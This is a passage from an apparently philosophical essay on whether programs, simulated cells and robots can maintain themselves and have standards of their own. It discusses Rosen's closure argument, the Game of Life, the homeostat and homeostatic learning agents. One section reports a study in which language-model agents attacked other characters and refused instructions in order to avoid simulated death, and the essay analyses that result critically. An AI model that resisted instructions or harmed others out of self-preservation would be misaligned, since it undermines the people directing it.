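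Enactivists could reply that the simulated habit decays because of a line of code that a programmer could delete, whereas nobody put decay into a brain. Alternatively, they could require the habits to belong to a living body. The first reply depends on whether a computer model of self-maintenance is a case of self-maintenance. The second gives up the idea that habits have norms in their own right, which was much of the extension's appeal. If neither reply works, their view implies that a very small program has a standard of its own, and many people will conclude that persisting through repetition isn't enough to give something a standard.

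Language models don't obviously qualify as agents even on the generous reading. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and find that it fails individuality because it neither produces nor sustains itself. It is also unclear whether "ChatGPT" refers to the network, the text passing through it or the hardware. It fails normativity because people chose the error measure used to train it, and nothing happens to it when it performs badly. It partly fails asymmetry because it does nothing until a prompt arrives. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes. They accept that adding software for memory and planning makes a model more of a source of its own activity.

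They call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. It performs operations that people define from outside, rather than actions that an agent defines for itself. It learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, so its output has the structure of purposeful activity even though the model has no purpose of its own. This description is better than "stochastic parrot", a common label for a program that repeats patterns of words without understanding them, because it explains how such a system can be so useful.

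Some of their evidence is out of date. They write that a model never realises its mistakes unless somebody prompts it to, but GPT-6 Astra checked its programs against what happened next in the game. Better scores don't affect the arguments about individuality and normativity, which don't depend on performance. Horibe and Suzuki reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They accept that a language model compresses its input into internal variables that then guide its output, but they deny that it has agency because engineers designed the whole arrangement to meet an external objective.

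The theory of habits gives a more specific reason. Using an ordinary language model doesn't change its parameters, so exercising a pattern doesn't strengthen it. But a model that writes notes to itself could have something like a habit. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra kept only what it wrote down, so a note would soon disappear unless Astra copied it forward. A note that led Astra to keep copying it would therefore sustain itself. There is no evidence that such notes give a model interests, but anyone who thinks that self-sustaining habits create norms should explain why these notes wouldn't.

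### Survival as a goal and as a precondition

An agent doesn't need to have survival as its goal. The examples of the father and the hunger striker show this, and the bee example suggests that the same is true of much simpler animals. If agency means only the flexible pursuit of some goal, an agent doesn't need to maintain itself either, and the robot vacuum already has a little agency.

It is harder to tell whether only self-maintaining systems can have standards of their own, because everything that clearly has them is alive and so maintains itself. People who do less to maintain themselves provide a partial test. Someone with locked-in syndrome may be able to move only her eyes. Others must feed her through a tube, and she may need a ventilator, yet people in this condition have dictated books by blinking. She contributes far less to her own upkeep than a healthy person does, but her judgement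 that a sentence is wrong is just as much her own. Her cells still maintain themselves, so she isn't a counterexample, but her case casts doubt on the idea that a standard belongs to someone because of the work she does to stay alive.

Closure and adaptivity are enough to give a bacterium needs, and those needs set one kind of standard for what matters. A person's commitments set another kind, which can override needs. Commitments may still depend on needs in some way that nobody has yet explained. Anyone who wants to deny that machines can be agents because they don't maintain themselves has to show that this dependence exists.

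## Whether self-maintenance can be computed

The claim that only self-maintaining systems can have standards of their own rules out programs only if no program can maintain itself. The best-known argument for something like this comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who claimed that organisms have a circular organization that no computer program can model completely. Jaeger and colleagues include a later version of his theory in their account of what an organism is.

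### Rosen's loop

Given an equation such as b = f(a), one can explain b by pointing to the input a or to the rule f. Rosen borrowed Aristotle's terms and called a the *material cause* of b and f its *efficient cause*. In a bacterium, sugar is a material cause of what metabolism makes, and the enzymes are efficient causes. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, explain that Rosen distinguished biology from physics by whether the efficient cause can itself be explained. A biologist can say that a bacterium has its enzymes because it made them, but a physicist has no further answer to why a planet obeys a certain law.

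In 1958 Rosen turned this idea into a model, the metabolism-repair system or (M,R)-system. It has three maps, which are rules that turn one thing into another:

metabolism: f(A) = B

repair: Φ(B) = f

replication: β(f) = Φ

Metabolism, meaning the cell's enzymes and whatever else controls its chemistry, turns raw materials, A, into products, B. Repair uses the products to make new enzymes as the old ones decay. Replication makes whatever carries out the repair, and does not refer to cell division.

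Something must then make β, something else must make that, and so on without end. Rosen stopped the regress by arguing that B, which the cell already makes, can do the work of β. This is the hardest step in his theory, and a clock face with only five hours, 0 to 4, makes it easier to follow. Sums on this clock wrap round, so 3 + 4 = 2. Suppose that the raw material is the number 1 and that metabolism adds 2, so the product is 3. Suppose also that each possible repair map has a number of its own. It adds this number to the product, and the total is the amount that the new metabolism will add. The repair map with the number 4 gets

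3 + 4 = 2

so it makes a metabolism that adds 2, which is the one the system already has. No other repair map would do this. Anyone who knows the product and the metabolism can therefore work out the repair map, by subtracting the product from the amount that metabolism adds:

2 − 3 = 4

"Subtract 3" is the replication map, and the 3 in it is the product B.

*Earth's Complexity Is Non-Computable* derives Rosen's replication map by fixing B, which turns a function of two inputs into a function of one. Programmers call this currying. For example, the cost of a bag of apples depends only on the number of apples once we fix the price of each one.

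A system is *closed to efficient causation* if it makes all its own efficient causes. It still takes in raw materials, so it isn't closed to material causes. Rosen held that a material system is an organism if and only if it has this closure. His efficient causes are much like Montévil and Mossio's constraints, but he also drew a conclusion about computers.

### Why Rosen thought no program could model it

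Rosen called a process simulable if a Turing machine can evaluate it, meaning that for any suitable input the machine eventually stops with the right output on its tape. He didn't deny that people can model parts of an organism, but he thought that no collection of such models, however large, would add up to the organism.

One of his reasons is the circularity. To specify f, a programmer has to specify Φ, which requires B, which requires f. If she breaks the loop by writing one of them herself, that part comes from her and not from the system.

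Another of his reasons was that simulation turns efficient causes into material ones. When a program simulates a cell, an enzyme that would act on sugar in a real cell becomes a symbol on the machine's tape, which doesn't act on anything. Only the machine's head acts, by reading and writing the symbols, and no Turing machine makes its own head.

The circularity is the weaker reason to think self-maintenance can't be computed. The five-hour clock has a loop of the right form, and a beginner could program it. A defender of Rosen may object that the programmer supplies the rule for addition, but a bacterium doesn't make the laws of chemistry either.

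The circle also disappears once time is considered. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument treats time and materials as irrelevant to living systems, which enactivists who rely on the argument cannot accept. A bacterium's current enzymes help to make the ones it will have in an hour, and no enzyme makes itself. A program can calculate each state of the bacterium from the one before, starting with what the bacterium inherited from its parent cell.

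### What Hofmeyr changed

Rosen's replication step works on the clock only because different repair maps never make the same metabolism from the same product. If two did, the metabolism and the product would not determine which one to make. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, regard this condition as a serious weakness of Rosen's model. They prefer the fabrication-assembly system, or (F,A)-system, which the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr developed to replace Rosen's model.

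In Hofmeyr's model, one part of f makes Φ and another part makes B by following separate instructions. The same ribosome, for example, makes different proteins depending on which genetic message it reads. The system still makes all its own efficient causes, but is open to new instructions as well as raw materials. Since part of f makes Φ directly, Φ no longer has to follow from f and B, so Rosen's awkward condition is unnecessary. Changing the instructions can also change what the cell makes, so such a system can evolve.

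This model is closer to a real cell, but it doesn't strengthen the argument against computers, because it still contains the loop and the reply about time still applies. If anything, it is easier to compare with a computer. Hofmeyr relates it to John von Neumann's universal constructor, an imaginary machine that builds whatever its instructions describe.

### A definition that refers to itself

Mossio and his co-authors addressed the circularity by writing Rosen's loop in the lambda calculus, a notation the logician Alonzo Church invented in the 1930s. Everything in it is a function, and a function can take any function as its input, including itself. This suits Rosen's loop, where B is a product in one equation and has to act as a function in another. The lambda calculus can compute exactly what Turing machines can.

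Programmers often define a function in terms of itself. The sum of the whole numbers up to n, for example, is

S(n) = 0 if n is 0, and n + S(n − 1) otherwise

so S(3) = 3 + S(2) = 3 + 2 + S(1) = 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6. To find S without already having it, let M be a procedure that takes any function s and returns a new one, which gives 0 for 0 and n + s(n − 1) for other numbers. S is the function that M leaves unchanged, so S = M(S), and mathematicians call it a fixed point of M. The lambda calculus has a general recipe for fixed points. Let W be the function that applies its input to itself and passes the result to M:

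W(x) = M(x(x))

If we now apply W to itself, we get

W(W) = M(W(W))

so W(W) is a fixed point of M. The definition of W mentions M but not S, so nothing in it is circular.

With B in the place of β, Rosen's equations are B = f(A), f = Φ(B) and Φ = B(f). Substituting the last into the second gives

f = (B(f))(B), where B = f(A)

This again defines f in terms of itself, and the recipe for fixed points applies. Mossio and colleagues conclude that there is no obstacle in principle to simulating closure to efficient causation. They add that closure may not capture everything important about living things, and that a richer definition could create obstacles.

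### Whether the computation has to end

Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, object that this result depends on a notion of computability that allows computations to run forever. They argue that the model is not computable if computations must end, because confirming that a system has closed all its loops in a finite time would require solving the halting problem.

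This argument has some merit. Applying the general recipe to the equation for f never produces a result, because evaluating f always requires evaluating f first. The sum S avoids this because n gets smaller at each step until it reaches 0.

But Rosen's equations have other solutions, for which every step ends. Let A be the function that takes two inputs, one after the other, and returns the first of them. Let f be the function that returns its input unchanged. Then:

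- B = f(A) = A, because f changes nothing.
- Φ = B(f), which is a function that ignores its next input and returns f.
- Φ(B) = f, as the repair equation requires.

The loop closes in three steps. We can see this despite the halting theorem, which rules out only a method for deciding whether a program halts that works for every program. A simulation of a cell has to be able to calculate the cell's state at any given time. Each of these calculations can end even if the cell goes on living, and the simulation as a whole doesn't have to halt.

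This solution is also a poor model of life, because it describes a metabolism that returns its food unchanged. Satisfying Rosen's equations is evidently not enough to make something an organism. Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, defend closure as Rosen's major insight and try to clear up the confusion about how he reached it. López-Díaz and colleagues cite them for the objection that solutions in the lambda calculus may not correspond to anything biological. The example supports that objection, but it gives no reason to think that a more realistic model would be uncomputable.

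Rubin and colleagues also appeal to protein folding, which Rosen regarded as a prime example of closure. A cell needs folded enzymes to maintain itself, and the enzymes fold properly only in the conditions the cell maintains. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins from their sequences, but Rubin and colleagues reply that its predictions are approximations and that it had to learn from laboratory data. Both points are true, but they would also be true if folding were perfectly computable and just too laborious to calculate from the laws of physics.

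The same paper is more useful when it distinguishes several meanings of "non-computable". Rosen claimed that no algorithm can generate an organism's behaviour. Maturana, Varela and later enactivists mostly claim that computational models do not explain meaning or autonomy, which could be true even if the models predicted behaviour perfectly. A reply based on the lambda calculus therefore applies only to Rosen's claim.

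### Automata that exchange messages

López-Díaz and colleagues claim that an (F,A)-system is equivalent to a group of communicating X-machines. An X-machine is a finite automaton with a memory. In their version, the memory stores the number of times a catalyst has acted. After a fixed number of uses, H, the machine enters a "death" state and the count returns to zero. The machines also send one another their states. They argue that a single machine cannot represent an organism's self-reference but that a swarm of machines can. They therefore call life hypercomputational, meaning that it can solve problems no Turing machine can.

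Their tables don't support this. If H is 10, an X-machine has 34 possible states and 11 possible values of its memory, or at most

34 × 11 = 374

combinations. A pair of machines has at most 374², which is 139,876. A Turing machine could store them all. It can also imitate a finite swarm of any size by updating the members one after another and keeping a record of their messages, which is slower but gives the same results. The model makes some choices at random, but the theorem of de Leeuw and his co-authors from 1956 suggests that this won't help, as long as the probabilities are computable.

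They also cite the mathematician Martin Davis for the principle that a machine with non-computable inputs can produce non-computable outputs. Davis meant this as a criticism of hypercomputation, since it doesn't explain where those inputs would come from. The tables contain no non-computable inputs, so if the equivalence is correct, it is a reason to think that an ordinary computer *can* simulate an (F,A)-system. They don't say how many X-machines a whole cell would need, but the same reasoning applies to any finite number.

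In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) explain why hypercomputation would be so surprising. Every general model of computation proposed so far, from the lambda calculus to cellular automata, has the same power as Turing machines. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that this is true of every possible model. Nobody can prove it, because "every possible model" has no exact definition.

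Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands think that cognitive scientists have too readily treated the Church-Turing thesis as a limit on minds as well as on computation. They take seriously the idea that some of what minds do is not computable. But they point out that every proof of undecidability in physics relies on something infinite, such as unlimited precision, and that nobody knows whether nature contains any such thing. To show that cells can do something no Turing machine can, one would have to find a feature of this kind in cells, and Rosen's loop isn't one.

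### Cells on a grid and in a test tube of numbers

Maturana and Varela themselves used a computer to illustrate autopoiesis, in a model they published with Ricardo Uribe in 1974. In the model, particles move on a grid. Most of them are raw material. A catalyst joins two particles of raw material into a link, links can bond into chains, and each link eventually decays back into raw material. Raw material can pass through a chain, but the catalyst cannot. If a chain closes around the catalyst, it becomes a membrane. The catalyst keeps making new links inside the membrane, and when a link in the membrane decays, a new one can drift into the gap.

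In the 1990s the engineer Barry McMullin tried to reproduce this and found that the published rules didn't work. The new links soon bonded to one another inside the cell and could no longer move to where the membrane needed repair. In 1997 he and Varela reported that the original program had contained another rule, missing from the 1974 paper, which stopped loose links near the membrane from bonding to each other. With this rule the membrane repaired itself. It is a weakness of the first demonstration of self-production that it depended on an undocumented rule, but real cells also depend on specific details of their chemistry.

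The model has a more basic limitation, which Rubin and colleagues mention. The catalyst comes from outside, and nothing in the cell makes it, so the system isn't closed to efficient causation. Piedrafita, Montero and colleagues (2010), in *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System*, simulated a system that is. It takes in three raw materials, S, T and U, and combines them in three reactions:

| Reaction | Catalyst |
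|---|---|
| S and T combine into ST | STU |
| ST and U combine into STU | SU |
| S and U combine into SU | STU |

The system makes both of its catalysts, and all three products decay. The simulation was deterministic because it solved ordinary differential equations for the concentrations.

The system could keep itself going indefinitely, but only if it started with enough STU. At a low rate of decay, 0.135 units were sufficient. At a higher rate it needed 11.46 units, about 85 times as much, and with less than that every reaction died out. ST alone could never start the system, because it doesn't react with any of the raw materials unless SU is already there. Once the system was running, the researchers suddenly removed all the STU, including the molecules in the middle of a reaction. The remaining SU made more STU out of ST, and the concentrations returned to their earlier values. If decay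 became too fast, the system collapsed, and slowing the decay again did not restart it.

Piedrafita and colleagues say that a system of this kind "can certainly be simulated". Two of them, María Luz Cárdenas and Athel Cornish-Bowden, also wrote the 2010 defence of closure, so one can evidently admire Rosen's loop without thinking that computers can't simulate it. Their system lacks the membrane that the 1974 model has. In 1999 Naoaki Ono and Takashi Ikegami described a simulated cell whose catalysts make both more catalysts and the particles of its membrane.

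Some claims to have programmed autopoiesis are much less convincing. In *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*, Connor and Defant (2026) describe a procedure in which several "perspectives" rate random signals, and each one's ratings shift toward the average. They prove that the corrections settle into a stable pattern and that the learning doesn't depend on the signals, which cancel out. But this independence doesn't make the procedure produce itself, because the number of perspectives and the competence of each one are fixed from the start and would stay the same if the learning stopped.

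### What a glider has and lacks

A glider in the Game of Life is a simpler case, in a completely deterministic world. In one of its shapes, three cells in a row are on, along with a fourth directly above the right end of the row and a fifth diagonally up and to the left of the fourth. At the next step, two of these five cells turn off and two others turn on. After four steps, the glider has its original shape again, one cell further along the diagonal. After eight steps, it contains none of the cells it started with.

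In a series of papers from 2004 on, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer analysed the glider as if it were an autopoietic system. Neighbouring cells turn each cell on or keep it on, and that cell in turn affects their next states. A cell that is on by itself goes off at the next step, so the glider persists only as a group of processes that keep one another going. Beer worked out which changes in its immediate surroundings a glider survives and which destroy it. He treated the survivable changes, together with the glider's responses to them, as its *cognitive domain*, Maturana and Varela's term for all the interactions a system can undergo without losing its organization.

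A glider thus has several of the features that are supposed to give organisms a standard of their own. It constantly replaces its parts, like Jonas's organism, and it can perish. It also roughly fits the core of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of an agent. Everything it does follows from a two-line rule, so a deterministic, computable system can have these features.

It has no way of maintaining itself. If someone switches off its top cell, it doesn't grow a new one, and within three steps it turns into a ring of six cells that never moves again. It doesn't steer away from patterns that would destroy it, so it isn't adaptive in Di Paolo's sense. Its boundary consists of cells that are off, which mark its edge but don't keep anything in or out. It also needs no energy or raw materials, because cells in this world turn on and off without using anything up. And it has no lasting parts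 that control faster processes, as an enzyme does, so it lacks closure in Montévil and Mossio's sense.

Varela later used an even simpler example, Bittorio, a ring of cells that switches between two stable patterns depending on the sequence of disturbances it meets. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands describe it as a "syntactic processor" that lacks something minds have, although they admit that nobody can say exactly what. Bittorio is less like an organism than the glider in one respect, because the ring continues to exist whatever happens to the pattern on it.

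### Simulated storms and simulated cells

A glider on a computer is a real glider, because a glider is a certain pattern on a grid with certain rules, and the grid can be in a computer's memory or on paper. A simulated storm, however, is not a real storm, and the philosopher John Searle remarked in 1980 that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. He was distinguishing the simulation of a process from its *instantiation*, which means an actual case of it.

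Piedrafita and colleagues' simulated chemical system is like the storm. When its catalysts decay, some numbers in the computer's memory get smaller, but no part of the computer wears out, and nothing gets repaired when the numbers recover. The computer uses about the same amount of electricity whether the simulated system thrives or collapses, and the simulated catalysts can't keep the computer running if someone unplugs it.

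The self-copying programs of Avida occupy actual memory, where other programs' copies can overwrite them, so a family of these programs lasts only because its members keep copying themselves. Anyone who accepts that a glider in the Game of Life maintains itself should accept that such a family does too. Its pattern actually persists in memory and is not just simulated. But the programs maintain only that pattern, and don't build or repair the processor that carries out their instructions. A bacterium also depends on its surroundings, but it makes the enzymes and ribosomes that carry out its own reactions.

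Rosen's argument treated two separate claims as one. The first is that no program can describe self-maintenance completely, which the working models make doubtful. The second is that a program running such a description isn't thereby maintaining itself, and this would be true even if it simulated a bacterium down to the last molecule. Rosen's remark that no Turing machine makes its own head is sound if we read it as the second claim. Mossio and colleagues accept the remark, and even say that in this sense life is "definitely not computable", while insisting that a program can simulate its closure. Their position is consistent because simulating closure contradicts only the first claim.

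Conversely, even if the chemistry of cells turned out not to be computable, a machine might still maintain itself by using the same chemistry. So if Rosen was right about description, a self-maintaining machine might still be possible, but it would have to be more than a computer.

### Whether computation depends on an observer

Alexander Lerchner (2026) uses the term *abstraction fallacy* for the mistake of confusing a description with the thing it describes. He argues that computation is a map that people impose on a physical system, and that running a program therefore cannot produce consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, support his argument and trace similar ones back several decades, to Searle and beyond.

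Lerchner thinks that giving the program a body doesn't help. A robot's sensors turn heat or light into voltages, a converter that people calibrated turns the voltages into numbers, and motors turn the program's results into movement, so the program itself only handles numbers. Whatever this implies about consciousness, it doesn't carry over to self-maintenance, because a program that only handles numbers can still make a robot's arm replace one of the robot's worn gears.

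Someone might think that computation depends on an observer because a simple circuit can compute different functions depending on how we read its voltages, and nothing in the circuit makes one reading correct. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the circuit computes "and", because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same circuit computes "or", because the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

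The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski defend a mechanistic view, on which computation is a real property of certain physical mechanisms and depends on how their parts are organized and what role each part plays. A mechanist can say that the circuit responds differently to two ranges of voltage, whatever anyone calls them, and that the rest of the machine depends on this difference. A rock has no parts with that role, so it doesn't compute, however anyone labels its states.

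Bishop and Nasuto call this an important advance but deny that it solves the problem. They argue that the physical facts don't settle which physical differences count as different states, where the system ends or how to map the computation onto it, so somebody still has to decide. Mechanists can fairly reply that biologists make similar decisions about where an organ ends without concluding that hearts depend on observers. The circuit example shows that the physical facts sometimes fit more than one computation equally well, but not that they fit every computation, so the mechanists seem to be right that the matter is at least partly objective.

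Neither view implies that a simulated cell maintains itself. If the mechanists are right, the computer really is computing, but computing an enzyme's concentration doesn't produce the enzyme. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands make a similar point with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that controls a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outward and partly close the steam valve. A program can model the governor, but that doesn't make the governor a computer, and the model doesn't control any steam.

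If Bishop and Nasuto are right, however, "it is only running a program" is itself just one description of a machine, and it doesn't establish what else the machine is doing. They leave open the possibility that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical organization, and they stress the role of metabolism in that organization. By the same reasoning, we have to look at what happens to a machine's parts to find out whether it maintains itself, regardless of whether someone can also describe it as a computer.

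## Machines built to keep themselves going

Since the 1940s, researchers have been building machines that have something to maintain. Most only keep some quantity within limits, and their parts would last just as long if the machines failed to do this. But they show how a need can determine what a system responds to, and in some recent machines, failure can impair part of how the machine itself works.

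### The homeostat

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby demonstrated a machine that he called the homeostat. It consisted of four boxes, each with a pivoting magnet on top that moved like a compass needle. The position of each needle determined the current that its box sent to the others, so a push on one needle disturbed them all. If a needle swung too far from the middle, a switch in its box moved to the next of 25 positions, which changed how the box reacted to the currents it received. The switches kept moving until they reached a combination that brought every needle back. There were

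25⁴ = 390,625

combinations. Ashby took the settings from a table of random numbers, but once he had wired them in, each switch went through its positions in a fixed order.

The homeostat could recover from changes that Ashby hadn't prepared it for, such as a reversed connection between two boxes. Recovering was all it did, and his colleague Grey Walter called it a sleeping machine, but Ashby thought it showed a great deal. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, quotes his claim that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". On this view, a pendulum selects hanging straight down, and an animal's selections differ only in being more complicated. Nave replies that if this is all a goal is, then either everything has goals or nothing does.

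In 2000, Di Paolo tried a version of Ashby's idea in a simulated robot that moved toward lights. The connections between its artificial neurons changed whenever a neuron's activity left a certain range. He used simulated evolution to find robots that approached lights and kept their neurons in range. When he swapped the left and right light sensors, the robots moved away from the lights and their neurons left the range. The connections then kept changing until, in many cases, the robots approached lights again. Di Paolo later pointed out the weakness of this result, which is that he could just as well have evolved robots whose neurons stayed in range when they fled from lights. Nothing in the robot depended on light the way a bacterium depends on sugar.

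### Deriving reward from need

The designer of a reinforcement learning program normally decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed deriving the reward from the state of the body instead. They wanted to explain how animals learn, and they started from an older idea in psychology, that animals act to reduce their drives. In their theory every internal quantity, such as energy or water, has a set-point. The drive is the distance of all these quantities from their set-points, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive. In a simple version with two quantities,

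drive = √(energy deficit² + water deficit²)

Suppose that an agent is short of 60 units of energy and 20 of water. Its drive is √(60² + 20²), or 63.2. It can eat something that restores 20 units of energy or drink something that restores 20 units of water:

- If it eats, the drive falls to √(40² + 20²) = 44.7, so the food is worth 18.5.
- If it drinks, the drive falls to √(60² + 0²) = 60, so the water is worth 3.2.

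If the agent is short of 20 units of energy and 60 of water, the two values swap. If it is short of neither, the same food is worth −20, because eating it pushes the agent's energy past the set-point. The food and water are the same in every case. The agent's own state determines what matters to it now, through simple, deterministic arithmetic.

One need also affects the value of meeting another. To an agent with an energy deficit of 60, the food is worth 20 if the agent isn't thirsty, but only 12.7 if it also has a water deficit of 60. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reports that researchers have observed this kind of competition between needs in animals.

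Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximizes this reward also minimizes its deviations from the set-points, as long as it values later rewards less than earlier ones. A small example shows why. An agent with a single deficit of 60 can eliminate it in two steps by any of three routes. In the last column, the second reward counts for 90 percent of its size.

| Route | Deficit after each step | Total reward | Total with later reward discounted |
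|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0, then 0 | 60 + 0 = 60 | 60 |
| Delayed | 60, then 0 | 0 + 60 = 60 | 54 |
| Worse first | 100, then 0 | −40 + 100 = 60 | 50 |

Without discounting, the direct route gives the agent no more total reward than a detour, because the reward for reducing the deficit cancels the penalty for having increased it. With discounting, the agent gets more total reward by recovering sooner.

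Di Paolo defines adaptivity in terms of the limits of survival, whereas this drive measures only the distance from an ideal. If a deficit of 100 were fatal, the agent could not take the third route, but nothing in the formula rules it out. Programmers therefore often add a rule that ends a run when a quantity passes a limit.

Even so, the theory explains how something can become relevant before it has any effect on the body. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, researchers injected animals with alcohol once a day, always after the same cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to raise their temperature in response to the cue. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do the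 same. Nobody had programmed them to treat the cue as important, but it was the only cue they received, so they didn't have to pick it out from others.

### Agents that only have to stay alive

Later programs use neural networks and have many more options to choose from. Yoshida and colleagues report that simulated creatures with homeostatic rewards learned to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food, though they were not rewarded for moving itself. In a 2024 version, the creature saw through a simulated camera, and an analysis found that the parts of the image relevant to the creature's survival had the most influence on the trained network. In another 2024 study, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi used the method to control a real robot, which learned to walk to "food", to rest when its motors were hot and to shiver when they were cold.

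Programs that seek novelty do so because a programmer decided that novelty is good. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) propose building in only the goal of staying alive and letting curiosity develop from it. Their "mortal agent" would learn to survive in many different settings, using a network with a memory of its recent observations, actions and rewards. Earlier research had shown that such networks can learn how to learn, so they explore a new setting efficiently from the start. Horibe and Yoshida expect a mortal agent to acquire the same skill because agents that explore well find food sooner.

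They report no experiments on this, so it remains a hypothesis. It would be a good remedy for the main weakness of the curious program that kept watching wallpaper while smoke filled the room. A mortal agent would study wallpaper only to the extent that studying such things had tended to help it survive.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes an experiment with pairs of simulated agents, each of which had to maintain its own internal state. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's state. In another, the partner's distress directly worsened the agent's own state. The agents helped each other only in the second condition. This is unsurprising, because a partner's hunger could affect an agent's reward only by affecting the agent's drive. But it is a clear example of a program that had information and didn't use it because its own internal state didn't depend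 on it.

### Machines whose own working is at risk

For most of these agents, hunger is a number that has no effect on how well they can look for food. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that really are vulnerable, using soft materials, which can tear, with sensors throughout so that a robot could detect damage to itself and act to prevent it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* defines an agent as vulnerable if being in a poor state makes it less able to improve that state, as when a hungry animal becomes too weak to hunt.

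In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested the idea on neural networks that sorted pictures, such as handwritten digits. The pictures a network sorted could raise or lower its learning rate, which determines how much it changes after each example. A network that sorted them badly could therefore damage its ability to learn. The researchers kept changing which label went with which picture, so the networks had to keep unlearning what they had learned. The vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed most often.

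This suggests that vulnerability can be useful to engineers, but it is weaker evidence that anything mattered to the networks. Only their learning rate was at risk. A network whose learning rate fell to zero would have kept sorting digits, though badly, and a researcher could have restored the setting in a second.

Language models have no comparable setting that depends on how well they do, but they sometimes behave as if they had something to lose. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had models control characters in a simulated world. The characters used up energy, died when it ran out, and could gather food, share it, attack one another or reproduce. Nobody told the models to survive. When food was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked other characters more than 80 percent of the time. In another test, the researchers told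 the models to fetch treasure from the far side of a deadly poison zone. Many refused, and compliance fell from 100 percent to 33 percent.

These models departed from their instructions, and avoiding death explains their behaviour in more than one task. This is the right kind of evidence for a standard that the prompt didn't supply. But the models learned from a great many stories and reports in which people try not to die, so they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. Also, a character's death had no effect on the network that controlled it.

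One could test this by renaming the characters' energy "blue" and having them leave the game, instead of dying, when it ran out. If the models then stopped protecting it, their apparent self-preservation would depend on words like "death". A homeostatic agent would still protect it, since its reward depends on the quantity and not on its name.

### Robots that take in parts

Some robots do change physically to keep working. In *Robot Metabolism* (2025), Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University describe robots made of bars that can lengthen and shorten, with magnets at their ends. Separate bars crawled together and joined into flat shapes, which folded themselves into three-dimensional ones. A robot shaped like a triangular pyramid picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it 66.5 percent faster downhill. The robots could also replace bars that had stopped working.

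This is closer to self-maintenance than changing a number in a simulation, because the robot's physical body lasts longer if it finds new parts. The word "metabolism" still seems too generous, because a bacterium breaks down sugar and builds its own enzymes from the pieces, whereas each of these bars already has a motor and battery when the robot gets it. If all the factories closed, the robots could take parts from one another for a while, but none could make a new part.

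### Whose goal it is

Yoshida and colleagues think homeostatic rewards have an advantage because they come from the agent's body and not from an external reward system. Critics can answer that somebody still chose the set-points. If a programmer changes an agent's energy set-point from 100 to 5, the agent will keep its energy near 5 just as skilfully. The programmer also decides how fast energy runs down and how much each deficit counts.

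Defenders reply that natural selection fixed the bacterium's set-points in much the same way. Biologists have since produced an even closer parallel. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built all of a bacterium's genes from a sequence stored on a computer and transplanted them into a cell of a related species, which then lived and divided according to its new genes. By 2016 the team had designed a version with only 473 genes by removing those it could live without. Food is no less good for this bacterium than for any other, even though people decided which genes it has. So a standard can't belong permanently to a designer just because the designer wrote it.

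Another objection is that a robot's "death" isn't final. Jaeger argues in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* that an algorithm expends no energy to persist, and that people can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how it works. The way homeostatic agents learn makes this objection look strong. In training, a simulated agent may starve to death thousands of times, but the same network continues after each death, slightly improved. A bacterium that starves to death can't learn from it.

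But people can store bacteria too. Laboratories keep them for years at about −80°C and then revive them, and the Venter team had its bacterium's genes on a computer. Having a copy also doesn't make death harmless. A bacterium that has just divided has a nearly identical twin, but the twin doesn't help it if it starves. The objection is sound only if the agent is the program. If the agent is a particular robot, a copy of its program in another robot doesn't help it any more than the twin helps the starving bacterium.

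Nave offers a better reply for those who think that organisms differ from machines. Her example is the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which keeps the transmission lines at 400 kilovolts. When people use more power, the centre can order a hydroelectric station in Wales to release water from a mountain reservoir. It also forecasts demand and acts in advance. It even has something at stake, because it runs on electricity and would stop if it failed at its task and its backup generators eventually ran out.

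But the control centre's transistors and copper wires would still be there, and it would work as before once somebody restored the power. Nave argues that the control centre has to succeed to keep running but not to keep existing, whereas a cell has to succeed to do either. The standards that machines and organisms follow differ in the same way. Sugar counts as good for a bacterium because of parts that the bacterium builds, and it can build them only if it gets food. A robot stores its set-point on a factory-made chip, which would last just as long if the robot never reached its charger again.

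This is the best reply to the comparison with evolution, because it doesn't depend on where either standard came from. The contrast is a matter of degree, though. Transistors eventually wear out, and organisms never renew some of their parts, such as the proteins at the centre of the human eye's lens. How fast the parts decay therefore matters less than whether the system's own activity replaces them.

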